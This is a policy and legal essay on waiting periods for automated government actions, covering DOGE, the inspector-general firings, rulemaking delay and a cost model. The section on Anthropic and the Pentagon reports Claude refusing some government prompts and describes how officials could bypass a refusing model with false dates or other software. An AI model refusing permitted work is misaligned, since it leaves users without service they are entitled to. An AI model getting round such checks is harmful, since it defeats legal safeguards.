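The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has pointed out, in writing about environmental precautions, that acting can cause irreversible losses, such as a destroyed forest, but so can refusing to act, which may destroy an opportunity. The example above deducts only 10 for waiting, but a delay could also reduce the benefit of a lawful action. If the benefit fell from 100 to 50, waiting would be worth 20, still more than the 12 from acting at once. If it fell to 30, waiting would be worth only 8, and the agency should act at once. The two options are equal when delay removes about 63 percent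 of the benefit.

A waiting period clearly does not suit some automated actions, such as blocking a cyberattack, which would be useless a month late. Waiting can also hurt the people the presumption is supposed to protect. A rule that suspended every irreversible automated act could delay the approval of an urgent medical treatment, since a treatment cannot be undone once given.

Sunstein's point is a good reason to reject an absolute ban, but it is compatible with a presumption that the government can rebut by showing what would be lost by waiting. The rule should also apply only when the government takes something away, so that benefits and approvals continue in the meantime. Some cases will remain difficult because one person's loss protects another. Suspending a dangerous doctor's license, for instance, may end the doctor's career but save a patient's life. A reviewer would need to compare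 the two harms, and the agency should be able to act before the review if it has strong evidence of immediate danger.

### What counts as automated

An agency could try to avoid the presumption by having an official sign the list. If a signature were enough for an action to count as human, the rule would cover very little. ACUS (2024), a report for the federal body that studies administrative procedure, calls a "human in the loop" an unsatisfactory safeguard because human review is not always meaningful.

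A broader definition may cover too much or be hard to apply. The Transparent Automated Governance Act would have covered "augmented" decisions, in which software only helps. Once officials use AI for most of their reading and drafting, that could include nearly everything an agency does. The phrase "substantially traceable" in *Law-Following AI* is narrower, but lawyers could argue for months over what counts as substantial. According to epicenter.works, Austrian courts ask whether an official kept "decisive influence" over the decision, but nobody has worked out how to apply that test to a model that can't fully explain its output.

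Logs could make such a test more practical. Suppose software makes 100,000 proposals to end benefits and an official rejects 100. If an independent check of a random sample suggests that 5 percent of the proposals were wrong, the official caught at most 100 of about 5,000 mistakes, or 2 percent. A court could reasonably conclude that the software had made the decisions. The small number of rejections alone would not prove this, because an official reviewing very accurate software would also reject few proposals.

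Even a perfect definition of automated action would treat people in the same position differently. Officials chose about 400 of the humanities grants without ChatGPT, but those grantees lost their funding in the same mass email as everyone else, and the harm to them was just as hard to undo. The definition could count the email as automation, but it would then cover almost any modern government notice.

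A simpler rule would drop the word "automated" and apply to any action that takes something from many people in a short time and does harm that is hard to undo. It would cover the foreign student terminations whether or not an official had signed them. It would also cover mass decisions that officials had made carefully by hand, but an agency that had examined each case would have the records to rebut the presumption quickly.

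## Whether built-in delays bind the executive that runs the system

A law against hasty, irreversible action has to constrain an executive branch that runs the software, employs the people who operate it and often decides what the law means. In February 2025, President Trump signed an order making the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general binding on everyone in the executive branch. A civil servant who believes a waiting period applies can't take that position officially if the attorney general disagrees. Rozenshtein warns that a president could read limits on government AI narrowly or ignore them.

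### Six ways around a delay

In software, a waiting period is a setting. If an agency holds each termination of benefits in a queue for 14 days, an administrator can change the delay to zero. Officials can also avoid the wait without changing the queue.

| Way around the delay | Example |
|---|---|
| Reconfigure the system | Homeland Security opened its SAVE citizenship check to bulk uploads without the 30 days' notice the Privacy Act requires |
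| Waive the rule | Treasury's Do Not Pay waiver, which Congress had authorized, removed the 30-day wait after Congress receives a data-matching agreement |
| Read the rule narrowly | Agencies treated the mass firing of probationary employees as individual dismissals, which do not need 60 days' notice |
| Use another system | Fox sent the humanities grant cancellations from an email account outside the agency's system |
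| Replace the person who objects | Treasury put the official who oversaw federal payments on leave |
| Ignore the rule | Trump dismissed inspectors general without giving Congress 30 days' notice |

### The inspectors general

Inspectors general look for waste, fraud and misconduct inside federal agencies. A president may dismiss them but must notify Congress 30 days beforehand. In 2020 Trump dismissed two, citing only a loss of confidence. Congress responded by tightening the law in 2022 (The Washington Times, 2025), and a president must now also give "detailed and case-specific reasons" (Law & Crime).

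On January 24, 2025, four days into Trump's second term, the White House personnel office dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, effective immediately, in a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities." The agencies then cut off the inspectors' access to devices, networks and buildings, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*. Congress had received no notice. The top Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee asked for the notice and the reasons for the dismissals, but they had received no reply when a court ruled eight months later, CBS News reports.

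Eight of the inspectors general sued on February 12. Judge Ana Reyes turned down their request for an emergency order two days later. At a hearing in March, Reyes doubted that reinstatement would achieve much, because the president could put them on leave at once and dismiss them lawfully after 30 days. While the eight waited for a decision, Trump nominated replacements for four of them.

Reyes ruled 243 days after the dismissals, on September 24. She found it obvious that Trump had violated the law, but she refused to reinstate anyone. She wrote that being unable to work for 30 days "is not irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). Government Executive (2025) quotes her calling the missing notice "a statutory violation, not a structural breach". Reyes postponed the question of back pay because the Supreme Court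 had agreed to hear *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the president's power to dismiss members of independent commissions.

The 30-day notice period before a president removes an inspector general exists mainly to give Congress time to object. Congress did not sue, so the judge weighed only what the inspectors general had lost, which was a month in jobs the president could have removed them from anyway.

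### Treasury's payment systems

The Treasury's Bureau of the Fiscal Service sends more than a billion federal payments a year, worth over $5 trillion. Two officials normally have to act before a payment is made. A certifying officer, usually at the agency that owes the money, confirms that the payment is correct and lawful, and may have to repay it personally if it is not. A disbursing officer, usually at Treasury, then sends it.

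In late January 2025, DOGE staff sought access to these systems. News organizations reported that Tom Krause, a software executive who led the DOGE team at Treasury, wanted to hold back foreign aid payments. David Lebryk, the career official who oversaw the bureau, replied that Treasury had no legal authority to stop a payment another agency had certified. Treasury put Lebryk on leave, and he retired at the end of the month. The new Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, approved the access and soon gave Krause Lebryk's former duties.

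Treasury said the DOGE staff would be able to read data but not change it. The department later told a court that one staff member, Marko Elez, had mistakenly received permission to change data in a payment system for a brief period, though it found no sign that he had changed any.

Nineteen states sued on February 7, and a judge restricted DOGE's access the next day, citing the risk that confidential data would leak. A second judge, Jeannette Vargas, kept limits in place on February 21 and relaxed them that spring as DOGE staff completed training. The states got relief much faster than the inspectors general because a court could not undo a leak of bank details.

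### Personal liability

Liability gave Treasury's officials a reason to be careful, but it did not protect Lebryk's job. A certifying officer may have to repay an improper payment but owes nothing for refusing a proper one, so an official unsure about 10,000 benefit payments is safer stopping them. To slow wrongful cutoffs, Congress would have to make someone certify that each person had received notice and that the waiting period had ended, with a penalty for certifying falsely.

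O'Keefe would model the penalties for using unapproved AI on the Antideficiency Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to knowingly and willfully spend money that Congress has not provided. Prosecutors are not known to have brought a case under that act. They work for the president, who can also pardon federal crimes. An official with a Justice Department opinion approving an action can argue that any violation was not willful.

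Automation further weakens the threat of prosecution as a safeguard, because the government needs fewer people willing to take that risk and, as O'Keefe notes, the threat does not deter software.

### Funding conditions

Congress can forbid an agency to spend money on an action until a waiting period ends. For example, the law that ended the 2025 shutdown canceled the shutdown layoffs and barred agencies from spending money on new ones until January 30, 2026.

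The cancellation, which Judge Illston enforced that December, probably mattered more than the spending ban. The employees she reinstated had already lost their jobs, and a ban on future spending would not have given those jobs back. Because Congress had said that the layoffs had no effect, the judge only had to decide whether the law covered these employees' layoffs.

A president has to sign a funding condition, or Congress has to override a veto. Trump signed this one because it was part of a deal to reopen the government. Conditions in annual spending laws also expire, as this one did after less than three months. And a funding condition can't take away a power the Constitution gives the president.

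Congress can also restrain the executive less formally, by refusing to fund more staff, but that would do little to slow an agency whose software does the work.

### A second key outside the agency

Government software could require digital signatures from both the agency and an outsider before releasing a batch of benefit cutoffs. The outsider would sign once the waiting period had ended. But if the agency runs the program that checks the signatures, one of its administrators could switch the check off, so the outsider would have to run that program as well.

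The Constitution limits who outside the executive branch can overrule it. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court considered a law that let either house of Congress overrule the attorney general's decision to let someone stay in the country. In 1974, an immigration judge suspended the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, who had come from Kenya as a student and overstayed his visa. The House voted the next year to reverse that decision. The Court held that Congress can change a person's legal rights only by passing a bill through both houses and presenting it to the president.

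Under *Chadha*, Congress can't give one house, a committee or a committee chair the power to approve or block executive action. Congress can still require an agency to report its plans and then wait, because Congress would have to pass another law to stop them. In a footnote, the Court distinguished such "report and wait" rules from the veto it struck down. O'Keefe's proposal for congressional approval also avoids this problem, because each approval would be an ordinary law.

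The Government Accountability Office could hold a copy of an agency's logs and report that a waiting period had not ended, but under *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) it probably could not decide whether the cutoffs went ahead. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down part of a deficit law that let the office's head, the comptroller general, decide spending cuts that the president then had to carry out. The Court held that deciding the cuts was executive work, which Congress can't give to an official it can remove. In 1987, Congress responded by giving the job to the White House budget office.

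An independent commission inside the executive branch would avoid both rulings but conflict with the unitary executive theory, which holds that the Constitution gives the president control of all executive power. Rozenshtein calls this the dominant position at the Supreme Court. In 2020, for example, the Court held that the president could dismiss the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will. If the same rule applied to the commissioners, the president could dismiss any who refused to use the key.

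The theory is a weaker objection to the waiting period itself. It concerns who controls executive officials, and even a president with complete control of them must carry out the laws Congress passes. The inspectors general rule was more vulnerable than most because it delayed the president's use of the removal power, which the theory protects most strongly. A rule delaying benefit cutoffs would restrict only a power that Congress had granted.

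Judges are better protected from the president, and search warrants already require their approval. Congress could require judicial approval for some enforcement actions too, but federal judges generally decide disputes between parties and might not be able to supervise routine administration.

States can check the federal executive if they run part of a federal program. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that the federal government can't order state officials to administer federal law, so governors could still refuse to carry out a mass benefit review, as some did in the 1980s. This check works only while the federal government needs the states' staff or computers.

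### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company that supplies AI to the government can also set limits on its use. The dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, shows how a president can respond. Anthropic's contract terms banned using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and could not alter the model or shut it down once it was in use.

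In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He said that if it did not, he would label it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits.

Anthropic refused, and on February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The government's personnel office blocked access to Claude immediately, and other agencies followed within days. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, after most of this had happened.

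The designation rested on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| Date in 2026 | Judge Rita Lin, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Blocks the measures for now | – |
| April | – | Refuses to block the designation for now |
| August 27 | Rules for Anthropic | – |
| September 25 | – | Rules for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| October 13 | – | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

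Judge Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it and had not first given the company a chance to respond. The law at issue covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she ruled that an open disagreement over contract terms was not such a risk. She barred the government from enforcing the measures, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*.

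The appeals court applied a 2018 law whose broader definition covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that when the judges refused to act in April, they contrasted "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with the military's needs during an active conflict. In September the majority held that the Pentagon could exclude Anthropic even if the company's motives were good. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Anthropic can therefore win in California and remain excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain.

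Anthropic argues in its petition for rehearing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse predicted on November 20 that the full D.C. Circuit would probably take the case, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

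For now, the ruling makes it risky for other suppliers to insist on limits. Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that any company replacing Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis from a technology trade association, argues that the ruling treats openly stated contract terms as hostile acts. The government can also avoid suppliers altogether. Rozenshtein notes that when DOGE used Meta's Llama 2 model on federal employees' emails, Meta could not have refused, because anyone can download and run that model.

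The Pentagon's objection to vendor limits is still serious. A company able to halt unlawful actions could also halt lawful ones, and voters can't remove its executives. A waiting period set by Congress would avoid this problem. It would also narrow what an "all lawful uses" contract allows, since acting before the period ended would be unlawful. But the supplier would still need to find out that the government was breaking the rule, which Anthropic could not have done.

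### Models that refuse

A model trained to refuse unlawful tasks, as proposals for law-following AI envisage, would not need its maker to monitor its use. But refusals can count against a supplier. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit supported its view of the Pentagon's decision by citing occasions when Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from performing tasks for government users. Lin gave a much milder account of a 2025 incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, in which the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

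If Congress required models to refuse to act before a waiting period ends, an agency would find it harder to treat a refusal as a defect. Checking a waiting period is easier than answering most legal questions, because a model only has to compare two dates. But the model would still rely on the agency for those dates, and an official could enter a false notice date. An official could also ask the model to draft the cutoff letters and have other software send them early.

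The table compares the possible safeguards.

| Safeguard | Who enforces it | Main weakness | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding condition | Courts, if someone can sue | Needs the president's signature or a veto override; may expire | Helped reverse the shutdown layoffs |
| Personal liability | Mainly the Justice Department | The president controls prosecutors and can pardon | Did not keep Lebryk in charge of payments |
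| Key held by one house of Congress or the Government Accountability Office | The keyholder | Unconstitutional under *Chadha* or *Bowsher* | The Supreme Court struck down comparable powers |
| Key held by a commission | The commissioners | The president may be able to dismiss them | Trump dismissed inspectors general despite the notice rule |
| Key held by a judge | The judge | May not extend to routine administration | Works for search warrants |
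| Key held by a state | The governor | Needs a program that depends on state staff or systems | Helped halt the disability reviews |
| Vendor terms | The company | The government can switch or punish suppliers | Anthropic lost its Pentagon business and is still in court |
| Model that refuses | The model | The agency can replace it or give it false information | The appeals court counted refusals against Anthropic |

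### Whether a breakable delay still helps

A supporter of waiting periods could reply that a delay is useful even if the president can break it, because the violation is visible. A judge would not have to decide whether an agency's action was otherwise lawful to see that it came on day five of a 30-day wait.

Even a clear violation may not lead to an action being reversed. The inspectors general did not return to their jobs, although their dismissals were public knowledge within days and the judge called the violation obvious. But a court would have less reason to overlook a skipped waiting period if the action itself was unlawful. The president could have properly dismissed the inspectors general a month later, whereas DOGE could not have lawfully canceled the humanities grants after any wait. A 30-day wait would have given those grantees a chance to stop the cancellations altogether.

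The two courts in the Anthropic dispute disagreed about whether skipping notice mattered. The 2018 law lets an agency delay notice if national security urgently requires it, and the appeals court held that any mistake in using that exception was harmless. The Pentagon sent its reasons on March 19, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth rejected the response in June. By that reasoning, an agency can act first and repair the violation by holding a hearing afterwards before the same official.

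Lin did not accept that the errors in her case were harmless. The Pentagon mainly feared that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, and Lin found that the company could easily have shown beforehand that it was unable to. Government lawyers later stopped defending the Pentagon's claim. Lin also found that the Pentagon had skipped an internal check. Its rules require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, did the assessment instead.

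The shutdown layoffs best support the reply, because Congress had decided in advance what a court should do. If a statute only requires an agency to wait, a judge may conclude that the affected person lost only the waiting period, whereas a statute that voids early action gives the judge a remedy to apply. The president could still defy a court order, but that would be a much more serious step than missing a notice deadline.

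Violations are also harder to see in software than they were in these cases. The inspectors general knew at once because they received an email and lost their building passes. Nobody outside a benefits agency would see an administrator change a 14-day hold to zero. Each notice should therefore state the earliest date on which payments can stop. A recipient whose payments stopped before that date could then prove the violation with the notice and a bank statement, without the agency's logs.

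## What imposed delay costs government and the public

A waiting period that constrains the government more effectively also does more harm when the government's decision is right. Critics of administrative procedure have made this argument about regulations for more than 30 years, and researchers have studied the pace of rulemaking far more closely than waiting periods for automated decisions.

### Ossification

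In *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, McGarity (1992) argued that agencies could no longer make regulations efficiently because they had to complete so many procedures, analyses and outside reviews. Legal scholars call this ossification. In 1946 the Administrative Procedure Act required little more than public comment and a "concise general statement" of the agency's reasons. Courts later expected agencies to disclose their data, answer every important comment and start again if the final rule differed too much from the proposal. The White House added a review of costs and benefits, and Congress added studies of the effects on small businesses and local governments.

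Critics argue that these duties make agencies timid as well as slow. An agency that expects a lawsuit may weaken a rule or drop it. McGarity also saw agencies turning to methods that gave the public less say. If mass actions required a waiting period, officials might similarly split them into smaller ones to avoid it.

*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) examined 2,718 regulations the Interior Department issued between 1950 and 1990. Before 1976 the department finished about 80 percent of its rules within 200 days of proposing them, but afterwards only about 40 percent. Even so, its yearly output rose by more than half, it still finished about 88 percent of its proposals, and only 17 rules took five years or more. Some of the extra time may have been well spent. The National Park Service's average final rule grew from 849 words to 4,014, partly because the agency now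 answered comments it had once dismissed in a sentence.

An earlier study by the same two scholars, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, covered all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006. It found that procedural constraints might speed up rulemaking, although the effect could fade or reverse as a proposal aged.

*Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (Pierce, 2012) argues in reply that most regulations are uncontroversial and nobody expects them to be slow, and that ossification affects the roughly 100 rules a year with the largest economic stakes. The Interior study also started counting at the proposal, when an agency may already have done most of the work. Pierce cited a study of 90 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules on toxic air pollution, in which the stage before the proposal took more than twice as long as the stage after it.

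Both sides can cite later studies of how long major rules take. Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* concluded that the typical major rule moves quickly enough. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reported a much longer average from a study by the advocacy group Public Citizen. Both studies measured from a rule's first appearance on the government's published agenda, but a few very slow rules raise an average much more than a median. Some of the slowest rules come from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) examined.

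| Source | Rules | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Yackee and Yackee | Interior Department, proposed 1976–1990 | 65% within a year of the proposal, 90% within about two |
| Pierce | 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution | About 4 years before the proposal and 1.5 after |
| Cato Institute | 361 major rules, 2005–2014 | Median 401 days; 11% took more than five years |
| Legal Planet | Economically significant rules | Average about 2.5 years; almost 4 at the EPA |
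| GAO | OSHA standards, 1981–2010 | Average more than 7 years; range 15 months to 19 years |

Ossification therefore appears to slow a minority of important rules and to have little effect on the rest. It is less clear how much procedure contributes to the delay. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes a study of 150 EPA rules that found almost no link between White House review and how long a rule took. Political priority also matters. The Obama administration finished 61 major rules under its health care and banking laws by the end of 2012, about two and a half years after Congress passed those laws.

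Carrigan and Mills (2019), in *Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review*, found that agencies finished major rules sooner when they closely involved more kinds of staff, but that rules finished sooner appeared more likely to lose in court.

This research mostly concerns procedures that create work, such as studies and written answers, so it gives more reason for caution about impact assessments and prior approval than about a fixed 30-day wait, during which the agency need not do anything. But the "concise general statement" grew to hundreds of pages for major rules, and courts could expand a duty to give notice in the same way. Congress could limit that risk by specifying exactly what a notice must contain.

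AI will make even a simple wait more noticeable. The Transportation Department's general counsel said that getting a draft rule from Google's Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*. A 30-day wait is 8 percent of the total time if an action takes a year to prepare, but 97 percent if it takes a day. Officials will be more impatient with the wait, but they may also have done less thinking beforehand. DOGE proposed allowing 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-written proposal to deregulate, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation.

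### Who benefits from the extra time

Bagley argues that delay favors people who already have money and organization, because they can use the time to lobby Congress, threaten a lawsuit or wait for an election. On the 90 EPA rules that Pierce cited, industry submitted 81 percent of the comments and public interest groups 4 percent. Industry also had 170 times as many contacts with the EPA as those groups did before the agency published its proposals. An agency that does nothing, or quietly stops enforcing a rule, faces almost no procedure, so each new requirement for action tends to protect the status quo. According to the Niskanen Center, writers who want government to build and deliver more, including Ezra Klein and Jen Pahlka, have taken up this argument.

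A waiting period for automated action could have the same bias. Suppose the government must wait 30 days before ending any payment. A family on a $900 monthly benefit receives another $900, while a company with a $500 million annual contract receives about another $41 million. The company can spend some of that on lawyers and is much more likely to use the month to get the decision reversed.

But writing a useful comment on a pollution rule takes expertise, whereas an automatic waiting period protects a family even if it does nothing, at least until the period ends. One lawsuit during the wait can also protect everyone on the list. Bagley's criticism applies more strongly to safeguards that require each person to object, as in Robodebt and Michigan's fraud system.

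Bagley does not want to abolish procedure. The article calls choosing procedures an "optimization problem", in which lawmakers balance efficiency, legal rights and public accountability with little evidence of what each procedure achieves.

### Late payments, continuing fraud and longer queues

The harm from delay is most obvious in an emergency. In the spring of 2020, the US government sent about 160 million pandemic relief payments, worth $269 billion, in roughly two months. By the end of April, about 1.1 million of them, worth nearly $1.4 billion, had gone to people who had died. A 30-day hold might have allowed the government to catch these payments, but it would also have delayed relief to more than 100 living people for each payment it stopped.

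Someone who borrowed $1,200 from a payday lender during a month's delay, at a typical $15 per $100 every two weeks, would have paid about $360 in fees. If one recipient in 40 had done so, the fees would have matched the whole $1.4 billion. Checking the list against death records before paying would probably have prevented most of the mistakes without the delay.

Delaying a safety rule can lead to deaths. A witness told the Senate HELP Committee that a federal safety board had urged OSHA to regulate combustible dust after a series of fatal explosions. Two years later, with no rule in place, a sugar dust explosion in Georgia killed 14 workers. Three years after that, iron dust explosions in Tennessee killed five. A rule might not have prevented all these deaths, but the employers had no specific standard to follow. An emergency exception doesn't help if officials can't meet its conditions.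 By 2012, OSHA had not issued an emergency standard since 1983, because it had trouble gathering the evidence the law required.

Fraud cases are harder, because notice warns the person committing the fraud. If an agency finds 1,000 fake claims that each pay $900 a month, a 30-day wait costs $900,000. Assets can disappear within hours of a notice. The Supreme Court has treated movable property differently from real estate. In 1974 it let Puerto Rico seize a yacht without warning, partly because the owner might have sailed it away. In 1993 it generally required notice and a hearing before the government could seize a house.

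When someone could move the money, an immediate freeze followed by a quick hearing is therefore better than a waiting period. The agency holds the funds but can't spend them, so it can return them if it was wrong. A freeze can still hurt innocent people if nobody reviews it promptly. In late 2020 California's unemployment agency stopped payments on more than a million claims that a contractor's software had flagged as suspicious. More than half of the claims turned out to be genuine, and the people who had filed them lost their income during a pandemic.

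Slowing approvals harms eligible people. About 110,000 people who appealed refusals of Social Security disability benefits between 2008 and 2019 died before they received a final decision. Many were already very ill, so the wait did not necessarily cause their deaths, but any benefits they were owed came too late for them to use. Suppose an agency approves 50,000 applications a month for a $900 benefit, and 2 percent of the approvals are mistakes. Holding each approval for 30 days would delay 49 eligible applicants for every ineligible one, and at any time the eligible applicants would be waiting for a total of $44.1 million.

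People affected by an imposed delay would also have little legal recourse. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* explains that a court can order an agency to take a legally required action that it has unreasonably delayed. A delay that Congress itself imposed would be lawful.

### When a new government cannot change course

Voters may reasonably expect a new government to act on its promises before they vote again. One 30-day wait takes up about 2 percent of a president's four-year term, which seems modest, but waits can add up. If a reorganization needs ten consecutive steps and each requires its own 30-day wait, the waiting alone takes 300 days, or about a fifth of the term. A single wait for the whole plan would avoid this.

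Bagley uses the Clean Water Act to show how badly procedure can obstruct two successive administrations. The Supreme Court held in 2001 and 2006 that federal agencies had interpreted the Act's reach too broadly. Under President Obama, the agencies reviewed 1,200 scientific studies, received more than a million comments and issued a new rule in 2015. At the request of many commenters, the agencies added clear limits based on distance. States, including some that had requested those limits, then sued because the proposal had not contained them, and a court blocked the rule nationwide.

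The Trump administration suspended the rule, but in 2018 another court found that the administration should have taken public comment first. About half the states were then under the Obama rule and the rest under older rules that were probably unlawful. Seventeen years after the Supreme Court's first decision, neither administration had put its policy into effect across the country.

Agencies already time their rules around politics. *A Race for the Regs* found that agencies finish rules faster when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, and faster still when Congress sets a deadline. *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking* (2017) argues that agencies rush rules when the political climate is favorable and delay them when it is not. A minimum wait would limit the rushing, but it could also give officials who dislike a new government's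 policy an excuse to stall.

A waiting period could also favor an outgoing government. If only adverse actions had to wait, a president could award thousands of grants on the last day in office, and the next president would have to wait 30 days to cancel any of them. Requiring large awards to wait during the final month of a term, except for emergencies and routine benefits, would remove that advantage.

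### A model for the length of a delay

The right length depends on how much harm an unlawful action would do and how soon a court is likely to stop it. Suppose each day of delay costs 1, and there is a 10 percent chance that the action is unlawful and causes a loss of L. The wait prevents the loss only if a court intervenes before it ends. If q is the chance that the court does so within d days, the expected cost is:

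C = d + 0.1 × (1 − q) × L

The table uses invented inputs. A loss of 200 means that an unlawful action does as much harm as 200 days of delay.

| Delay | Chance that a court intervenes in time | Expected cost if L = 200 | Expected cost if L = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20 | 200 |
| 7 days | 20% | 23 | 167 |
| 14 days | 40% | 26 | 134 |
| 30 days | 70% | 36 | 90 |
| 60 days | 85% | 63 | 90 |

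With the smaller loss, acting immediately is best. With the larger loss, waiting 30 or 60 days has the same total cost, less than half that of acting immediately. The two waits are equal because extending the delay from 30 to 60 days adds 30 in delay costs and prevents 30 in expected losses.

Among these five choices, no delay is best if L is below 350, 14 days if it is between 350 and about 530, 30 days up to 2,000, and 60 days above that. A week is never the single best choice. If only 1 percent of actions are unlawful, a loss of 2,000 gives the same results as the first column, so no delay is best. A single waiting period for every automated action would therefore be too long for routine decisions and too short for the most dangerous ones.

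The model treats the loss as all or nothing, but a court that acts late may still prevent some harm. The first days of delay may also do much less harm than later ones, as when a company runs out of cash. The model may also overstate the court's chances of acting in time, since most humanities grantees waited 114 days for interim relief.

### Designs that cost less

Delaying only actions that take something away, as in the presumption outlined earlier, would avoid the late relief payments and longer queues. But it can be hard to tell which actions those are. A permit for a factory benefits its owner and may harm the neighbors. In a program with a fixed budget, such as housing vouchers, keeping an ineligible person enrolled for another month also keeps an eligible person on the waiting list. Lawmakers would have to decide whose loss counts, and a rule that always protects current recipients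 would favor existing arrangements, a bias Bagley criticizes.

Another option is to make the delay longer when an action affects more people, because reviewers can handle a few mistakes quickly but not thousands at once. Large actions are also more likely to attract a lawsuit within a month, so the wait is more likely to be useful. The number of people affected doesn't justify a longer delay by itself. If an action affects 100 times as many people, both the daily cost of waiting and the possible loss may be 100 times larger, which leaves the best delay in the model unchanged. An agency might divide 10,000 cancellations into 100 batches to get a shorter delay, so the rule should count everyone affected by the same policy over several months.

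A judge could also release lawful actions early. In the model with the larger loss and a 30-day wait, releasing every lawful action on day 10 and no unlawful ones would cut the average wait from 30 days to 12 and the expected cost from 90 to 72. But early release would do more harm than good if it let through more than about 13 percent of the unlawful actions that a court would otherwise have stopped. The government should therefore have to give the affected people its evidence before asking for release, and someone should argue their side even if none of them has a lawyer.

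Faster review reduces both delay and harm. If courts took half as long to reach each probability in the table, a 30-day wait would have an expected cost of 60 instead of 90 with the larger loss. With the smaller loss, a seven-day wait would have an expected cost of 19, slightly less than acting at once. Agencies could help by handing over their logs and selection rules on the day they send notices, which the government did not do in the humanities case.

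Deadlines seem to make agencies act faster. Littler's *Senate Hearing Examines Problems with Pace of OSHA Rulemaking* reports that nine of the 58 OSHA standards that GAO studied had deadlines set by law, and OSHA finished those in half the time on average. Congress may have set deadlines for the easier or more urgent standards, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference. A deadline for judges could lead to hasty rulings, especially if an agency's software produced many large cases at once.

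Congress would have to decide what happens if a judge misses the deadline. If the action went ahead automatically, an agency could benefit from overwhelming the court, but if it stayed suspended, a slow judge could block a lawful policy indefinitely. One compromise would be a single automatic 14-day extension, during which another judge would have to take the case if the first was unavailable.
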